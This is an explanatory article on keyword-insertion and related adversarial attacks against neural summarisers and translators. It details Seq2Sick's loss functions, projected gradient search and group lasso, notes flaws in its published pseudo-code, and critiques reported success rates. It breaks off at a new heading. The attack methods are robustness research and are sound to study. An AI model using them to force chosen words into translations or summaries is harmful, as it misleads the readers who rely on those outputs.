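# Forcing chosen words into machine summaries and translations: adversarial attacks on encoder-decoder models and how their robustness is measured

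## What is a keyword insertion attack on a summariser or translator?

A keyword insertion attack makes an automatic summariser or translator output a word chosen by the attacker. The attacker changes a few words or letters of the input text but leaves the program itself unchanged. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers build such inputs mainly to measure robustness. A system is less robust if smaller changes can make it produce a wrong output. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) aim to insert a predefined keyword into the translation while keeping the altered input sentence similar to the original.

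These attacks target encoder-decoder models, also called sequence-to-sequence or seq2seq models, which are neural networks that take in one text and produce another, possibly of a different length and word order. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the design as the standard one for machine translation. It is also used for summarisation, where the output is a shorter text in the same language.

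### From input text to output text

An encoder-decoder model uses a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Google translation system split "Jet makers feud" into the tokens J, et, makers, fe and ud. Splitting rare words lets a vocabulary of a few tens of thousands of tokens represent almost any text. Older systems used whole words and needed far larger vocabularies. The English-French translator in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) had 160,000 input words and 80,000 output words, and replaced any word outside those vocabularies with a single marker for "unknown".

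Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned in training (1,000 numbers per word in the system of Sutskever and colleagues). From there on the model computes only with numbers. The encoder turns the embeddings of the whole input into an internal representation. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, using the encoder's representation and the tokens it has already written. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

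*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is therefore also the most probable. To force a word into the output, an attacker looks for an input that lifts the word's logit above all the others at some position. The effect does not stop at that position, since each token the decoder writes becomes part of the basis for the next one.

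Research on these attacks covers two generations of encoder-decoder models. The older one uses LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read the input one token at a time and update a running state at each step. In the system of Sutskever and colleagues, the decoder received only the state after the last word, a list of 8,000 numbers. Later LSTM systems added attention, which lets the decoder weight the input positions differently for each word it writes. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the newer generation, the Transformer, which keeps attention but drops the step-by-step reading. Every encoder position can draw directly on every other input position, and every decoder position can draw on the whole encoded input. A swapped word can therefore influence a distant one in a single step, whereas in an LSTM encoder its influence has to pass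 through all the states in between.

Taking the most probable token at every step is the simplest way to produce a sentence, but it can miss the most probable sentence. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a toy vocabulary of "yes", "ok" and an end marker. The first word is "yes" with probability 0.5 and "ok" with probability 0.4. The step-by-step method picks "yes", and the best continuation is another "yes" at 0.4, so the pair has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. But "ok ok" has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Most translation systems avoid this mistake with beam search, which keeps the *k* best partial outputs, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and again keeps only the best *k*. With *k* = 2, the search keeps both "yes" and "ok" after the first step and finds "ok ok". Translation systems generally use a *k* between 5 and 10, though Sutskever and colleagues found that 2 already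 gave most of the benefit. Beam search makes the attack a little harder, because a word with the top logit at one position can still be dropped if another sentence scores higher than the one containing it.

### What the attacker may want

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) opened this line of research. It is named after its attack method, which uses the model's own gradients to search for replacement words. The paper illustrates how much one word can matter with the sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", which a translator should turn into "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten". If "verhaftet" (arrests) replaced "hilft" (helps), German readers would think the police were arresting the protesters. Cheng and colleagues wrote this altered output themselves and give no English input that produces it.

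*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) describes a wrongful arrest in 2017 that resulted from a mistake by Facebook's translator, which had turned the Arabic for "good morning" into "attack them". The translator had confused the Arabic word with another that differed from it by one character. The error was accidental, but it is the kind that an attacker would try to produce.

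The easiest attack is the untargeted one, which only has to make the output different or worse. Cheng and colleagues left it out of their experiments as trivial, because changing "the" or "a" in the output would count as a success.

Removing a particular word is a more demanding goal. In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, a translator rendered the German name "Auguste" as "Augustine". When they misspelled the name as "Afuiguste", the translator produced "Rutgers" instead. A writer might use this method to keep a name out of machine translations. Removing a word such as "not" or "kidding" can also corrupt a message.

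A non-overlapping attack has to change the output at every position. Formally, if *s*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the original output, then for every *t*, *s*ₜ must no longer have the highest logit at position *t*. The same words may still appear at other positions. When Cheng and colleagues changed "asia" to "lynn" in a sentence about Asia's leaders, the summary went from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". Both summaries contain "the world", but at different positions, so the attack succeeds.

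Then comes the insertion of a keyword, for which there are two definitions. Cheng and colleagues accept the chosen word at any position and place no condition on the rest of the output. Ebrahimi and colleagues want the new word to take the place of a particular old one while the remainder of the translation stays as it was. In their best-known type of example, the German text introduces a Dr. Bob Childs as a violin maker and psychotherapist. With "Psychotherapeut" misspelled as "Psy6hothearpeiut", the English output made him a "psychopath". (The translator was not very good to begin with. It had already turned the violin maker into a "wizard maker", and after the attack he was a "brick maker".)

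Inserting several keywords is the hardest goal, because the attack fails unless all of them appear. Cheng and colleagues rank keyword insertion as a whole as harder than the non-overlapping attack, but on every dataset they tried, this held only for three keywords. Attacks with one or two keywords succeeded more often than non-overlapping attacks. A single keyword can appear at any position in the output, while a non-overlapping attack has to change the word at every position.

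### Why text is harder to attack than an image

Research on adversarial examples began in earnest with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Images suit attackers because every pixel can be made very slightly brighter or darker, so an attacker can alter most of a picture without anyone noticing. Attackers can also directly use the standard mathematical tool, the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each number in the input to move the model's scores as desired.

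An attacker on images can spread a faint change over the whole picture, but words can't be changed so slightly. A model's embedding for "helps" is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and a point just beside it usually corresponds to no word. The attacker has to switch to a different token, which a human reader can see, and even one replaced word can change what a sentence means. Attackers on text therefore try to change as few words as possible.

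A decoder also has far more possible outputs than an image classifier. Common image benchmarks have 10 or 1,000 categories, while a decoder with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000¹⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) different outputs of ten tokens. An attack that forces an exact sentence has to produce one particular output out of all of these. Cheng and colleagues argue that encoder-decoder models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers because of this large output space and because word changes are visible.

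The argument is strong for whole sentences but much weaker for keywords. About one in 3,200 ten-token sequences contains a given token, and about one in 11 million contains two given tokens. These figures don't predict success rates, because a model is not equally likely to produce every sequence. But they do show that far more possible outputs contain a given keyword than match a given sentence, and that the number falls quickly with each added keyword.

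An attack's chance of success also depends on which word the attacker picks. Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose translators had English vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 words, thought success was unlikely for most possible target words. They mainly tried to force in the word that the decoder already ranked second at a given position. When they tried the hundredth-ranked word instead, they succeeded less than a tenth as often.

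### Who the attacker is and what access he has

The most obvious attacker is the person who writes the text. Someone who expects software to translate or summarise their post or press release can word it with that software in mind. The attacker could also be someone who can edit a document before it reaches the system. Developers may also attack their own system to find its weak points. The published experiments mostly resemble this last case, since Cheng and colleagues and Ebrahimi and colleagues all attacked models they had trained themselves.

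The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies these as evasion attacks, in which the model is already in use and the attacker controls only its input. Tampering with the training data is instead called a poisoning attack. What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much he knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he has the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. He can therefore compute gradients to find which changes to the input would raise the logit of the chosen word. Anyone who downloads an openly published model can do this. In a black-box attack, he can at most submit texts and see the output, like any user of an online translator. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, for instance when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

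NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks assume the attacker has full information about the system, and they are mainly used to test it against the worst case. A high white-box success rate therefore shows that a search with full information can find damaging inputs, but it doesn't show that an outsider could find them.

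### What "close to the original" can mean

All of these attacks must keep the altered input close to the original. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because anyone can get "verhaftet" out of a translator by typing in a sentence about an arrest. Researchers define closeness in at least three ways, and an input that is close by one definition may not be close by another.

A change to a text can be small in the sense that few words differ, which is easy to count. The count is often paired with BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for the overlap between two texts. BLEU combines the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word runs in one text that also occur in the other, with a deduction if the first text is shorter than the other. The score can stay high even when a change reverses the message. If "arrests" replaces "helps" in "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order",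 the new sentence keeps 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 4 of 6 runs of four, and scores 0.75.

Another meaning is that the text looks much the same, so that a reader takes the change for a typing error. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed single characters and let their strongest attacks alter up to 20% of them. Readers will easily pass over some of the results, but not one like "Psy6hothearpeiut".

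The strictest definition requires the changed input to mean the same as the original. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the output. If the meaning of the input has changed, a changed output may be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing one letter of the German word "nacht" (night) produces "nackt" (naked), which a translator can correctly render as "nude". They therefore allowed a letter change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary. Attacks that replace whole words have no such simple filter, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, argue that the reported results of targeted attacks on translators are largely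 overestimated.

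## How does an attacker compute an input that forces a chosen word?

Trying every possible change to the input would take far too long. A 30-word sentence contains 435 pairs of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens each pair has 2.5 billion possible replacements, so testing every two-word change would take about a trillion runs of the model. An attacker who has the model's weights can use the gradient to narrow the search.

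Seq2Sick, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, is built on this idea. It was posted as a preprint in March 2018 and published at the AAAI conference in 2020. Most earlier attacks on text were greedy, meaning they repeatedly found and made the best single replacement in the sentence, so the number of candidates grew with the sentence's length. Seq2Sick adjusts all positions at once. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Vision-fused Attack* (2024), which applies it to Chinese-English and Japanese-English translation.

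### The objective

Let *X* be the embeddings of the *N* input words, *x*₁ to *x*_N, and let *δ* be the changes to them. Each *δ*ᵢ is a list of numbers as long as the embedding it modifies. The attack looks for the *δ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*L*(*X* + *δ*) + *λ* · *R*(*δ*)

*L* is the attack loss, a number that falls as the model comes closer to producing what the attacker wants. *R* is a penalty on the size of the change to the input, weighted by *λ*. A small *λ* makes success more likely but allows larger changes. Cheng and colleagues set their weights to 1 in all experiments.

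A program trains a neural network by adjusting its weights to lower a loss on fixed inputs. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

### The loss for one keyword

A decoder that always takes the top token writes keyword *k* at position *t* if *k* has the highest logit there. Write *z*ₜ(*k*) for the keyword's logit at that position. Its strongest rival is whichever other word has the highest logit, and the gap between them is

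gapₜ = max over *y* ≠ *k* of *z*ₜ(*y*) − *z*ₜ(*k*)

A positive gap means that the keyword is behind, and a negative gap means that it leads. Since the attacker doesn't care where the keyword appears, one negative gap anywhere is enough. Cheng and colleagues therefore take the smallest gap over all output positions as the loss. Suppose the output has three positions with these logits:

| Output position | Strongest rival | Keyword | Gap |
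|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

The smallest gap is 0.6, so the loss is 0.6 and depends only on position two. A small step against the gradient changes the input to lower the rival's logit at position two, raise the keyword's, or both. After one step, the rival's logit might be 4.8 and the keyword's 4.7. After another, they might be 4.5 and 4.9, giving the keyword the highest logit at that position.

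The attack chooses the position again at every step, so if a change to the input brought the gap at position one below the gap at position two, the next step would work on position one. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' later attack also picks the position with the smallest gap at every step, and they found that the success rate dropped sharply when they fixed the position in advance.

One more ingredient is a lower limit on the gap. Without it, the search would go on widening the keyword's lead after the attack had already succeeded, and might change more words to do so. The full loss for one keyword is

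*L* = min over *t* of max{−*ε*, gapₜ}

where *ε* is zero or a positive number called the confidence margin. With *ε* = 0 the loss stops falling once the keyword draws level with its rival. With *ε* = 1 it falls until the keyword leads by a full point. According to Cheng and colleagues, a larger margin raises the success rate but takes more iterations.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues instead minimise the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the keyword's probability at the chosen position. If the two listed words were the only candidates at position two, the keyword's probability would be 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 0.35, and the cross-entropy about 1.04. Unlike the loss with a lower limit, cross-entropy keeps falling as the keyword's lead grows.

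Four of Seq2Sick's five authors had already used the keyword loss to attack image captioning, where an encoder-decoder model writes a sentence about a picture and the attacker alters the pixels. Their earlier paper, *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), tried both logits and probabilities and found similar results.

The logits at position two depend on the word the decoder has written at position one. An attacker who wanted an exact sentence could feed the decoder that sentence while computing the logits, but one who wants only a keyword doesn't know what the rest of the output will be. Chen and colleagues first feed the decoder the words of the original caption. After a set number of steps, they let the model write a new caption for the altered picture and continue with those words instead, so the logits in the table are only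 provisional.

### Two keywords at the same position

The obvious loss for several keywords, the sum of their individual losses, can be small even when one keyword is missing. Suppose a second keyword has logits of 2.0, 4.7 and 4.9 at the three positions above. Its gaps are 5.2, 0.3 and 1.4, so its smallest gap is also at position two.

The search now raises both keywords' logits at that position. After some steps, the second keyword might have a logit of 5.2, the first 5.1 and the original word 4.9. With *ε* = 0, the second keyword's loss is zero because it has the highest logit, and the first keyword's loss is 0.1 because it is 0.1 behind. The total loss is therefore only 0.1, but the output contains just one keyword because the decoder can't write two words at one position. Chen and colleagues call this keyword collision. In their example, "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely second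 words of a caption, so the caption can begin "A dog" or "A cat" but is unlikely to contain both animals.

To fix this, the loss uses a mask that excludes the other keywords from a position once one keyword has the top logit there. In the example, the first keyword can no longer use position two. Its smallest remaining gap is 4.1, at position one, so the search then tries to reduce that gap.

The mask can lead to a harder arrangement than necessary. Here it would have been easier to put the first keyword at position two and the second at position three, with starting gaps of 0.6 and 1.4. But the second keyword reached position two first, which left the other with a gap of 4.1. The search can still change the arrangement, because the mask depends on which words currently score highest, but nothing in the loss favours the better one.

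The formula for the mask in Seq2Sick seems to contain a slip. As Cheng and colleagues print it, a position gets an infinite loss if any keyword is on top there, including the keyword whose loss is being computed. Taken literally, this means that if the only keyword had just reached the top at position two, its loss would jump from about zero to 4.1, the gap at position one, and the search would try to insert the word a second time. The captioning paper avoids this by closing a position to a keyword only if a *different* keyword is on top there. Cheng and colleagues probably meant the same, since their text speaks of finding places for the "remaining keywords".

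### The loss for changing every word

The non-overlapping attack uses the same kind of gap with the sign reversed. If *s*ₜ is the original output word at position *t*, the loss is

*L* = Σₜ max{−*ε*, *z*ₜ(*s*ₜ) − max over *y* ≠ *s*ₜ of *z*ₜ(*y*)}

Each term is the original word's lead in logits over its strongest competitor. If the original words have logits of 7.2, 5.0 and 6.3, and their strongest competitors have 5.9, 4.6 and 6.0, the leads are 1.3, 0.4 and 0.3. With *ε* = 0, the loss is their sum, 2.0. The attack must eliminate all three leads, whereas the keyword attack had to close only one gap.

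Here the lower limit also prevents a very large change at one position, say a lead of −5, from outweighing two positions where the original word still ranks first. With the limit at zero, only the unchanged positions count.

### From embeddings back to words

The search so far allows embeddings to take any value, but almost no points in the embedding space correspond to words.

The simplest remedy is to let the search produce embeddings that match no real word, then round each one to the nearest real word at the end. Gong and colleagues used this method in 2018 against text classifiers. When Cheng and colleagues tried it for keyword attacks on 100 sentences from Gigaword, a collection of news texts and headlines, it failed on all 100. According to *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), the method also treats all words as equally vulnerable and replaces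 every one with its nearest neighbour, which makes the text incoherent.

Rounding fails because the nearest word can be far away, and moving that far can easily undo the search's progress. Even a large vocabulary leaves most of a space with several hundred dimensions empty. If 50,000 embeddings of length 1 pointed in random directions in 300 dimensions, a new random point of the same length would be about 1.41 away from a typical word and about 1.23 away from the nearest. The distances in an actual model will differ because real embeddings form clusters.

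Seq2Sick therefore uses projected gradient descent, which rounds after every step instead of once at the end. Each step moves the embeddings along the gradient, then replaces each one with the nearest embedding in *W*, the set of real word embeddings. The next gradient is computed on a sentence of real words, so later steps can compensate if rounding has spoiled the effect of the last one.

**Group lasso.** Rounding alone doesn't keep the number of changed words low. The usual penalty in attacks on images is the squared length of the change, which suits them because a tiny change to every pixel is harmless. For text it is the wrong penalty, since it makes changes smaller but hardly ever exactly zero, and most words end up replaced. Cheng and colleagues use the sum of the plain lengths instead:

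*R*(*δ*) = Σᵢ ‖*δ*ᵢ‖

where ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *δ*ᵢ. Statisticians call this penalty the group lasso. The numbers that belong to one word form a group, and the penalty tends to set whole groups to zero. (A penalty on each number separately would not help much, because changing only 10 of the 300 numbers in an embedding can still change the word.)

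In the algorithm, the penalty becomes a shrinkage step. If the step size is *η* and the penalty's weight is *λ*₁, the program shortens every *δ*ᵢ by *ηλ*₁, and sets it to zero if it was no longer than that to begin with. Take *ηλ*₁ = 0.5 and a five-word input, "policeman helps protesters keep order", in which a gradient step has moved the embeddings by these lengths:

| Word | Length of change | After group lasso | After squared penalty |
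|---|---|---|---|
| policeman | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| helps | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| protesters | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| keep | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| order | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

The group lasso leaves only "helps" displaced. The squared penalty with the same weight halves the length of every displacement, so all five words remain displaced. The projection then determines whether "helps" turns into another word. If another word lies 1.2 away in exactly the direction of the move, the shifted point is 0.8 from "helps" and 0.4 from the other word, so the program replaces "helps" with that word.

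**Staying near real words.** Cheng and colleagues add a third term, which they call gradient regularisation. It penalises the distance between each altered embedding and the nearest real one, to keep the search out of empty regions. The complete objective is

*L*(*X* + *δ*) + *λ*₁ Σᵢ ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ + *λ*₂ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖

with the condition that every *x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ is a real word embedding, where *w*ⱼ runs over the vocabulary.

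The third term seems redundant because the condition already requires every altered embedding to coincide with a real word, which makes the distance to the nearest word zero. If the program projects after every step, it also computes every gradient at a real word, where this term gives no useful direction. The term could make a difference if the program took several steps between projections.

### The algorithm

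With these parts in place, the search for a keyword runs as follows.

1. Start from the original sentence, with every *δ*ᵢ equal to zero.
2. Run the model on the current sentence and compute the keyword loss from the logits.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input embeddings. One backward pass through the network (back-propagation) gives the result for all words together.
4. Move every embedding a step of size *η* against the gradient.
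5. Shrink the changes with the group lasso, which returns most words to their original embeddings.
6. Replace each remaining altered embedding with the nearest real one. The result is a new sentence.
7. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and return the last sentence.

In one published example, the input was a news sentence saying that Boris Yeltsin had stayed home, "nursing a respiratory infection", and the summariser wrote "yeltsin stays home after illness". The attacker's keywords were "police" and "arrest". Seq2Sick replaced "nursing a" with "cops cops", and the summary became "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". Only two words changed, but "cops" is close in meaning to "police", and the objective does not rule out such replacements. Wu and colleagues therefore object that many such successes are not errors of the model.

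The penalty on *δ* measures distance between embeddings, not meaning, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that two words with nearby embeddings can have different meanings.

### What it costs

Computing the gradient takes little time because it needs only one backward pass per round, however long the sentence is. The projection takes most of the time because it compares each altered embedding with the whole vocabulary. For 30 words, a vocabulary of 50,000 and embeddings of 300 numbers, an exact comparison takes about 450 million multiplications per round. Seq2Sick searches only the model's own vocabulary, whereas the rounding method of Gong and colleagues searched an external set of embeddings with millions of words. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an approximate nearest-neighbour search would speed up the projection further.

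The attack takes little computing time. In tests by Sadrizadeh and colleagues on a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Seq2Sick took 38.4 seconds to insert the French word "guerre" (war) into a translation, and their own attack took 8.2 seconds.

### Misprints in the published pseudo-code

The Seq2Sick pseudo-code in the AAAI version doesn't work as written. The steps above follow the paper's equations and text instead, and differ from the pseudo-code in several places.

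The most damaging error is in the shrinkage step. The pseudo-code sets each *δ*ᵢ to zero before checking whether its length exceeds *ηλ*₁. The check always fails, so the program discards all earlier progress in every round. The preprint has the same error. The program should set a change to zero only if its length does not exceed *ηλ*₁.

Both versions wrongly add the gradient to *δ*, which would raise the loss and make the keyword less likely to appear. The program has to subtract the gradient, as Sadrizadeh and colleagues' algorithm does.

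The pseudo-code also has an odd order of steps, because it shrinks the changes before it takes the gradient step, whereas methods of this kind normally shrink them afterwards. An untouched word has no change to shrink, so when the gradient step moves it, the word goes to the projection without the group lasso having acted on that move. This could be deliberate, but it weakens the group lasso, which is supposed to keep most words unchanged.

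The remaining problems are minor. The letter *T* stands for both the number of keywords and the number of rounds. The pseudo-code leaves out the gradient of the third term, although the text explains how to compute it. In the preprint, the pseudo-code returns an undefined sentence *x*′, which the AAAI version corrects to *x*\*. Cheng and colleagues have published their source code, which is a safer guide than the pseudo-code for repeating the experiments.

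### How later attacks changed the method

Projecting after every step can also trap the search at the original word. Suppose the nearest useful word is 1.2 away and each gradient step covers 0.2. After one step the original word is still the closest, so the projection moves the embedding back to it. The next gradient is then identical, and the search repeats the same step. A larger step size would help, but it would also make the search coarser.

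Sadrizadeh and colleagues solve this by keeping a record of the sentences the search has already visited. They accept the rounded sentence only if it is new, and otherwise continue from the unrounded point, so small steps can add up. In the example, the embedding has moved 0.8 after four steps and is closer to the new word, so the search moves on to a new sentence. Their program stops as soon as the keyword appears in the translation.

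Sadrizadeh and colleagues also changed the penalty. Seq2Sick measures distance in the embedding space of the model under attack. They instead use embeddings from a separate language model, which they expect to capture meaning better, and average the cosine distance between old and new words. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two embeddings and is zero if they point the same way. They start with a penalty weight of 10 and, if the attack fails, try again with 4 and then 1, so that the search makes drastic changes only when milder ones have not worked.

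Wu and colleagues do without projection altogether. Their attack has the opposite aim, to make the correct translation of a word disappear, so they use a loss like Seq2Sick's with the sign reversed. For the input they set up a table *P* with one row per input token and one column per vocabulary entry, and they turn each row into probabilities with a noisy version of softmax known as Gumbel-softmax:

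*Γ*ᵢⱼ = exp((*P*ᵢⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ)/*τ*) / Σᵥ exp((*P*ᵢᵥ + *g*ᵢᵥ)/*τ*)

Here *g*ᵢⱼ is random noise, and the temperature *τ* controls how strongly the probability concentrates on one token. These probabilities change smoothly with the scores in the table, so gradient descent can adjust the scores without leaving the vocabulary. At the end, the program picks the most probable permitted token in each row and checks whether the translation is wrong. If not, it draws new noise and tries again, up to 100 times. Two language models, one left-to-right and one right-to-left, add a penalty for sentences that aren't fluent.

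TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, includes a recipe called Seq2SickCheng2018BlackBox, which its documentation describes as a greedy re-implementation of Seq2Sick without gradient descent. The recipe ranks the input words by importance and swaps them one after another, choosing from up to 50 neighbours for each word. By default it aims for non-overlapping output rather than a keyword. It uses neither group lasso nor projection, so its results are not evidence about the attack that Cheng and colleagues designed.

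## How well do the attacks work on summarisers?

Most of the evidence on forcing keywords into summaries comes from the Seq2Sick experiments. Cheng and colleagues attacked a two-layer LSTM with attention, which they had trained on 380,000 Gigaword examples to turn a single news sentence into a headline. They built one version with pretrained word embeddings and another that learned its embeddings from scratch, but they don't say which produced the published figures. Hardly anyone would build a summariser this way today, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

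The attacks were tested on 1,000 sentences from Gigaword, averaging 30.1 words. They were also tested on 624 sentences from DUC2003 and 500 from DUC2004, two test sets from a series of summarisation contests, averaging about 35.5 words per sentence. The keywords were drawn at random from the summariser's output vocabulary, leaving out words such as "a" and "the".

| Attack | Test set | Words changed | Success | Input BLEU |
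|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 keyword | Gigaword | 2.04 | 99.8% | 0.801 |
| | DUC2003 | 2.25 | 99.6% | 0.782 |
| | DUC2004 | 2.21 | 99.6% | 0.773 |
| 2 keywords | Gigaword | 4.96 | 96.5% | 0.523 |
| | DUC2003 | 5.57 | 87.6% | 0.457 |
| | DUC2004 | 5.1 | 87.8% | 0.421 |
| 3 keywords | Gigaword | 8.86 | 43.0% | 0.413 |
| | DUC2003 | 9.35 | 38.3% | 0.376 |
| | DUC2004 | 9.3 | 37.4% | 0.340 |
| Non-overlapping | Gigaword | 2.17 | 86.0% | 0.828 |
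| | DUC2003 | 2.90 | 85.2% | 0.774 |
| | DUC2004 | 2.50 | 84.2% | 0.816 |

On Gigaword, the attack forced a single keyword into the summary for 998 of the 1,000 sentences, changing about two words in each sentence. With two keywords, it succeeded for 96.5% of the sentences but changed about one word in six. With three, it failed more often than it succeeded and changed almost nine words out of 30.

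If each keyword's success were independent of the others, three would succeed almost as often as one, because 0.998³ is 99.4%. The actual figure is much lower, probably because the summaries have too little room. Those that Cheng and colleagues print have five to nine words, so three keywords would fill at least a third of the summary. The decoder would also have to fit three unrelated words into one plausible phrase.

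The BLEU scores add little information beyond the word counts. Two scattered changes in a 30-word sentence give a BLEU of about 0.82, and five give about 0.51, close to the 0.801 and 0.523 in the table. Cheng and colleagues cite the high scores as evidence that the changes are small, which is fair for one keyword but hardly for three. They also don't say whether the averages include failed attacks, which matters most for three keywords, where more than half the attacks failed.

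Cheng and colleagues don't compare Seq2Sick with the simplest attack, which is to type the keywords into the sentence and hope that the summariser copies them. For two keywords this adds two words, while Seq2Sick changed about five. The simple attack would sometimes fail, since a summariser leaves out most of its input, but without its success rate we can't tell how much the gradient search improves on it. Cheng and colleagues also write that they tested the importance of projection, group lasso and gradient regularisation, but the only such result they report is that rounding once at the end fails.

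They report one test on a newer design, a Transformer that reads pieces of words. The success rate for one keyword was 17% lower against this model and the input BLEU was 0.13 lower, and they conclude that the Transformer is more robust. But the experiment changed both the architecture and the tokens, so either could be responsible. They don't say which dataset they used, or whether 17% means percentage points. If it does, and if the dataset was Gigaword, the attack still worked about 83% of the time.

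### The "police arrest" examples

Cheng and colleagues show three successful attacks with the keywords "police" and "arrest". They note that Seq2Sick doesn't simply paste the keywords into the source. This is true of all three examples, but its edits are often close to pasting.

One source sentence begins "north korea is entering its fourth winter of chronic food shortages". The attack changed this to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the summary became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". The summary is nonsense because the altered sentence is nonsense. The summariser handled the synonyms as it should, replacing "detectives" with "police" and "apprehended" with "arrest".

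Another sentence reports that Congolese rebels had entered the town of Kindu. In the altered version "nordic detectives" had entered "UNK", the marker for an unknown word, and the summary was "nordic police arrest ## in congo", where ## stands for a two-digit number. Again "police" has a source in "detectives". But nobody in the altered sentence arrests anyone, and the number has no source either, so this summary contains a real error. (The change from "kindu" to "UNK" was probably no change at all for the model. Its summary of the original sentence already had "UNK" in place of the town, which suggests that the name was not in its vocabulary.)

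In the Yeltsin example, "cops cops" likewise accounts for "police", but the input has no counterpart to "arrest".

The keywords appear six times across the three examples, and in four of those cases the altered input contains a word with nearly the same meaning. In the other two, the keyword is "arrest" and directly follows "police". The decoder is likely to write "arrest" after "police" because the two words often appear together in news headlines. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that the words the attack put into the source tended to occur with the keyword in the training data. They concluded that the model had learned the association but failed to focus on the right part of the input.

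Three examples chosen by the attack's inventors can't show how common such cases are among the thousands of attacks. "Police" and "arrest" also aren't typical of keywords drawn at random, which would rarely form a phrase. But Cheng and colleagues didn't have anyone check the summaries against the altered sentences, so the success rates in the table include an unknown share of cases in which the summariser summarised the altered sentence correctly.

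The same problem affects the non-overlapping attack. In one source sentence, President Milosevic, under threat from NATO, "has ordered" most of his army back to barracks and will probably escape an attack. The attack replaced "ordered" with the name "jean-sebastien", which changed the summary from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". This counts as a success because no word stayed in its original position, but the new summary is a fair account of the sentence without its main verb.

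### Did the altered sentences keep their meaning and grammar?

Cheng and colleagues made two checks on the altered inputs, one for meaning and one for syntax.

To check whether the attack preserved meaning, they ran an online sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, on 500 sentences from DUC2003 before and after the attack. The label changed for only 11 sentences (2.2%). They took this as proof that almost all the altered sentences keep the same "semantic classification".

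Sentiment is a poor stand-in for meaning because a sentence's meaning can change completely while its sentiment stays the same. The altered sentence about North Korea still mentions food shortages, malnourished people and a risk of dying, so any sentiment classifier would probably call both it and the original negative, although one is about a country and the other about detectives. The altered sentence about Kindu replaces Congolese rebels with Nordic detectives, which changes who did what but not the tone.

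The figure also lacks a baseline for chance agreement. News is often negative, and if a classifier labelled 80% of news sentences negative and the rest positive, two sentences picked at random would get the same label 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Finally, Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the 500 sentences came from attacks with one, two or three keywords, or from the non-overlapping attack.

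The measure of syntax was perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text is according to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

| Input | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102.02 | 121.09 |
| Non-overlapping | 114.02 | 149.15 |
| 1 keyword | 159.54 | 199.01 |
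| 2 keywords | 352.12 | 384.80 |

In Cheng and colleagues' keyword attacks, perplexity rose by more than half with one keyword and more than tripled with two. They give no figure for three. These increases suggest that the keyword examples do not keep the original syntactic structure, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that their examples do.

These ratios understate how odd the new words are, because perplexity averages over all the words in a sentence and most of them were unchanged. A rough calculation from the DUC2003 averages, which attributes the whole loss of probability to the changed words, suggests that each one makes the sentence about 4 times less probable in the non-overlapping attack, about 1,150 times with one keyword and about 2,700 times with two. The non-overlapping attack can therefore work with fairly natural replacements, whereas keyword insertion needs words that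 are badly out of place. High perplexity doesn't prove that a sentence is ungrammatical, since a grammatical sentence about an unlikely event can also have it, but "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter" is clearly ungrammatical.

### Synonym swaps against pretrained summarisers

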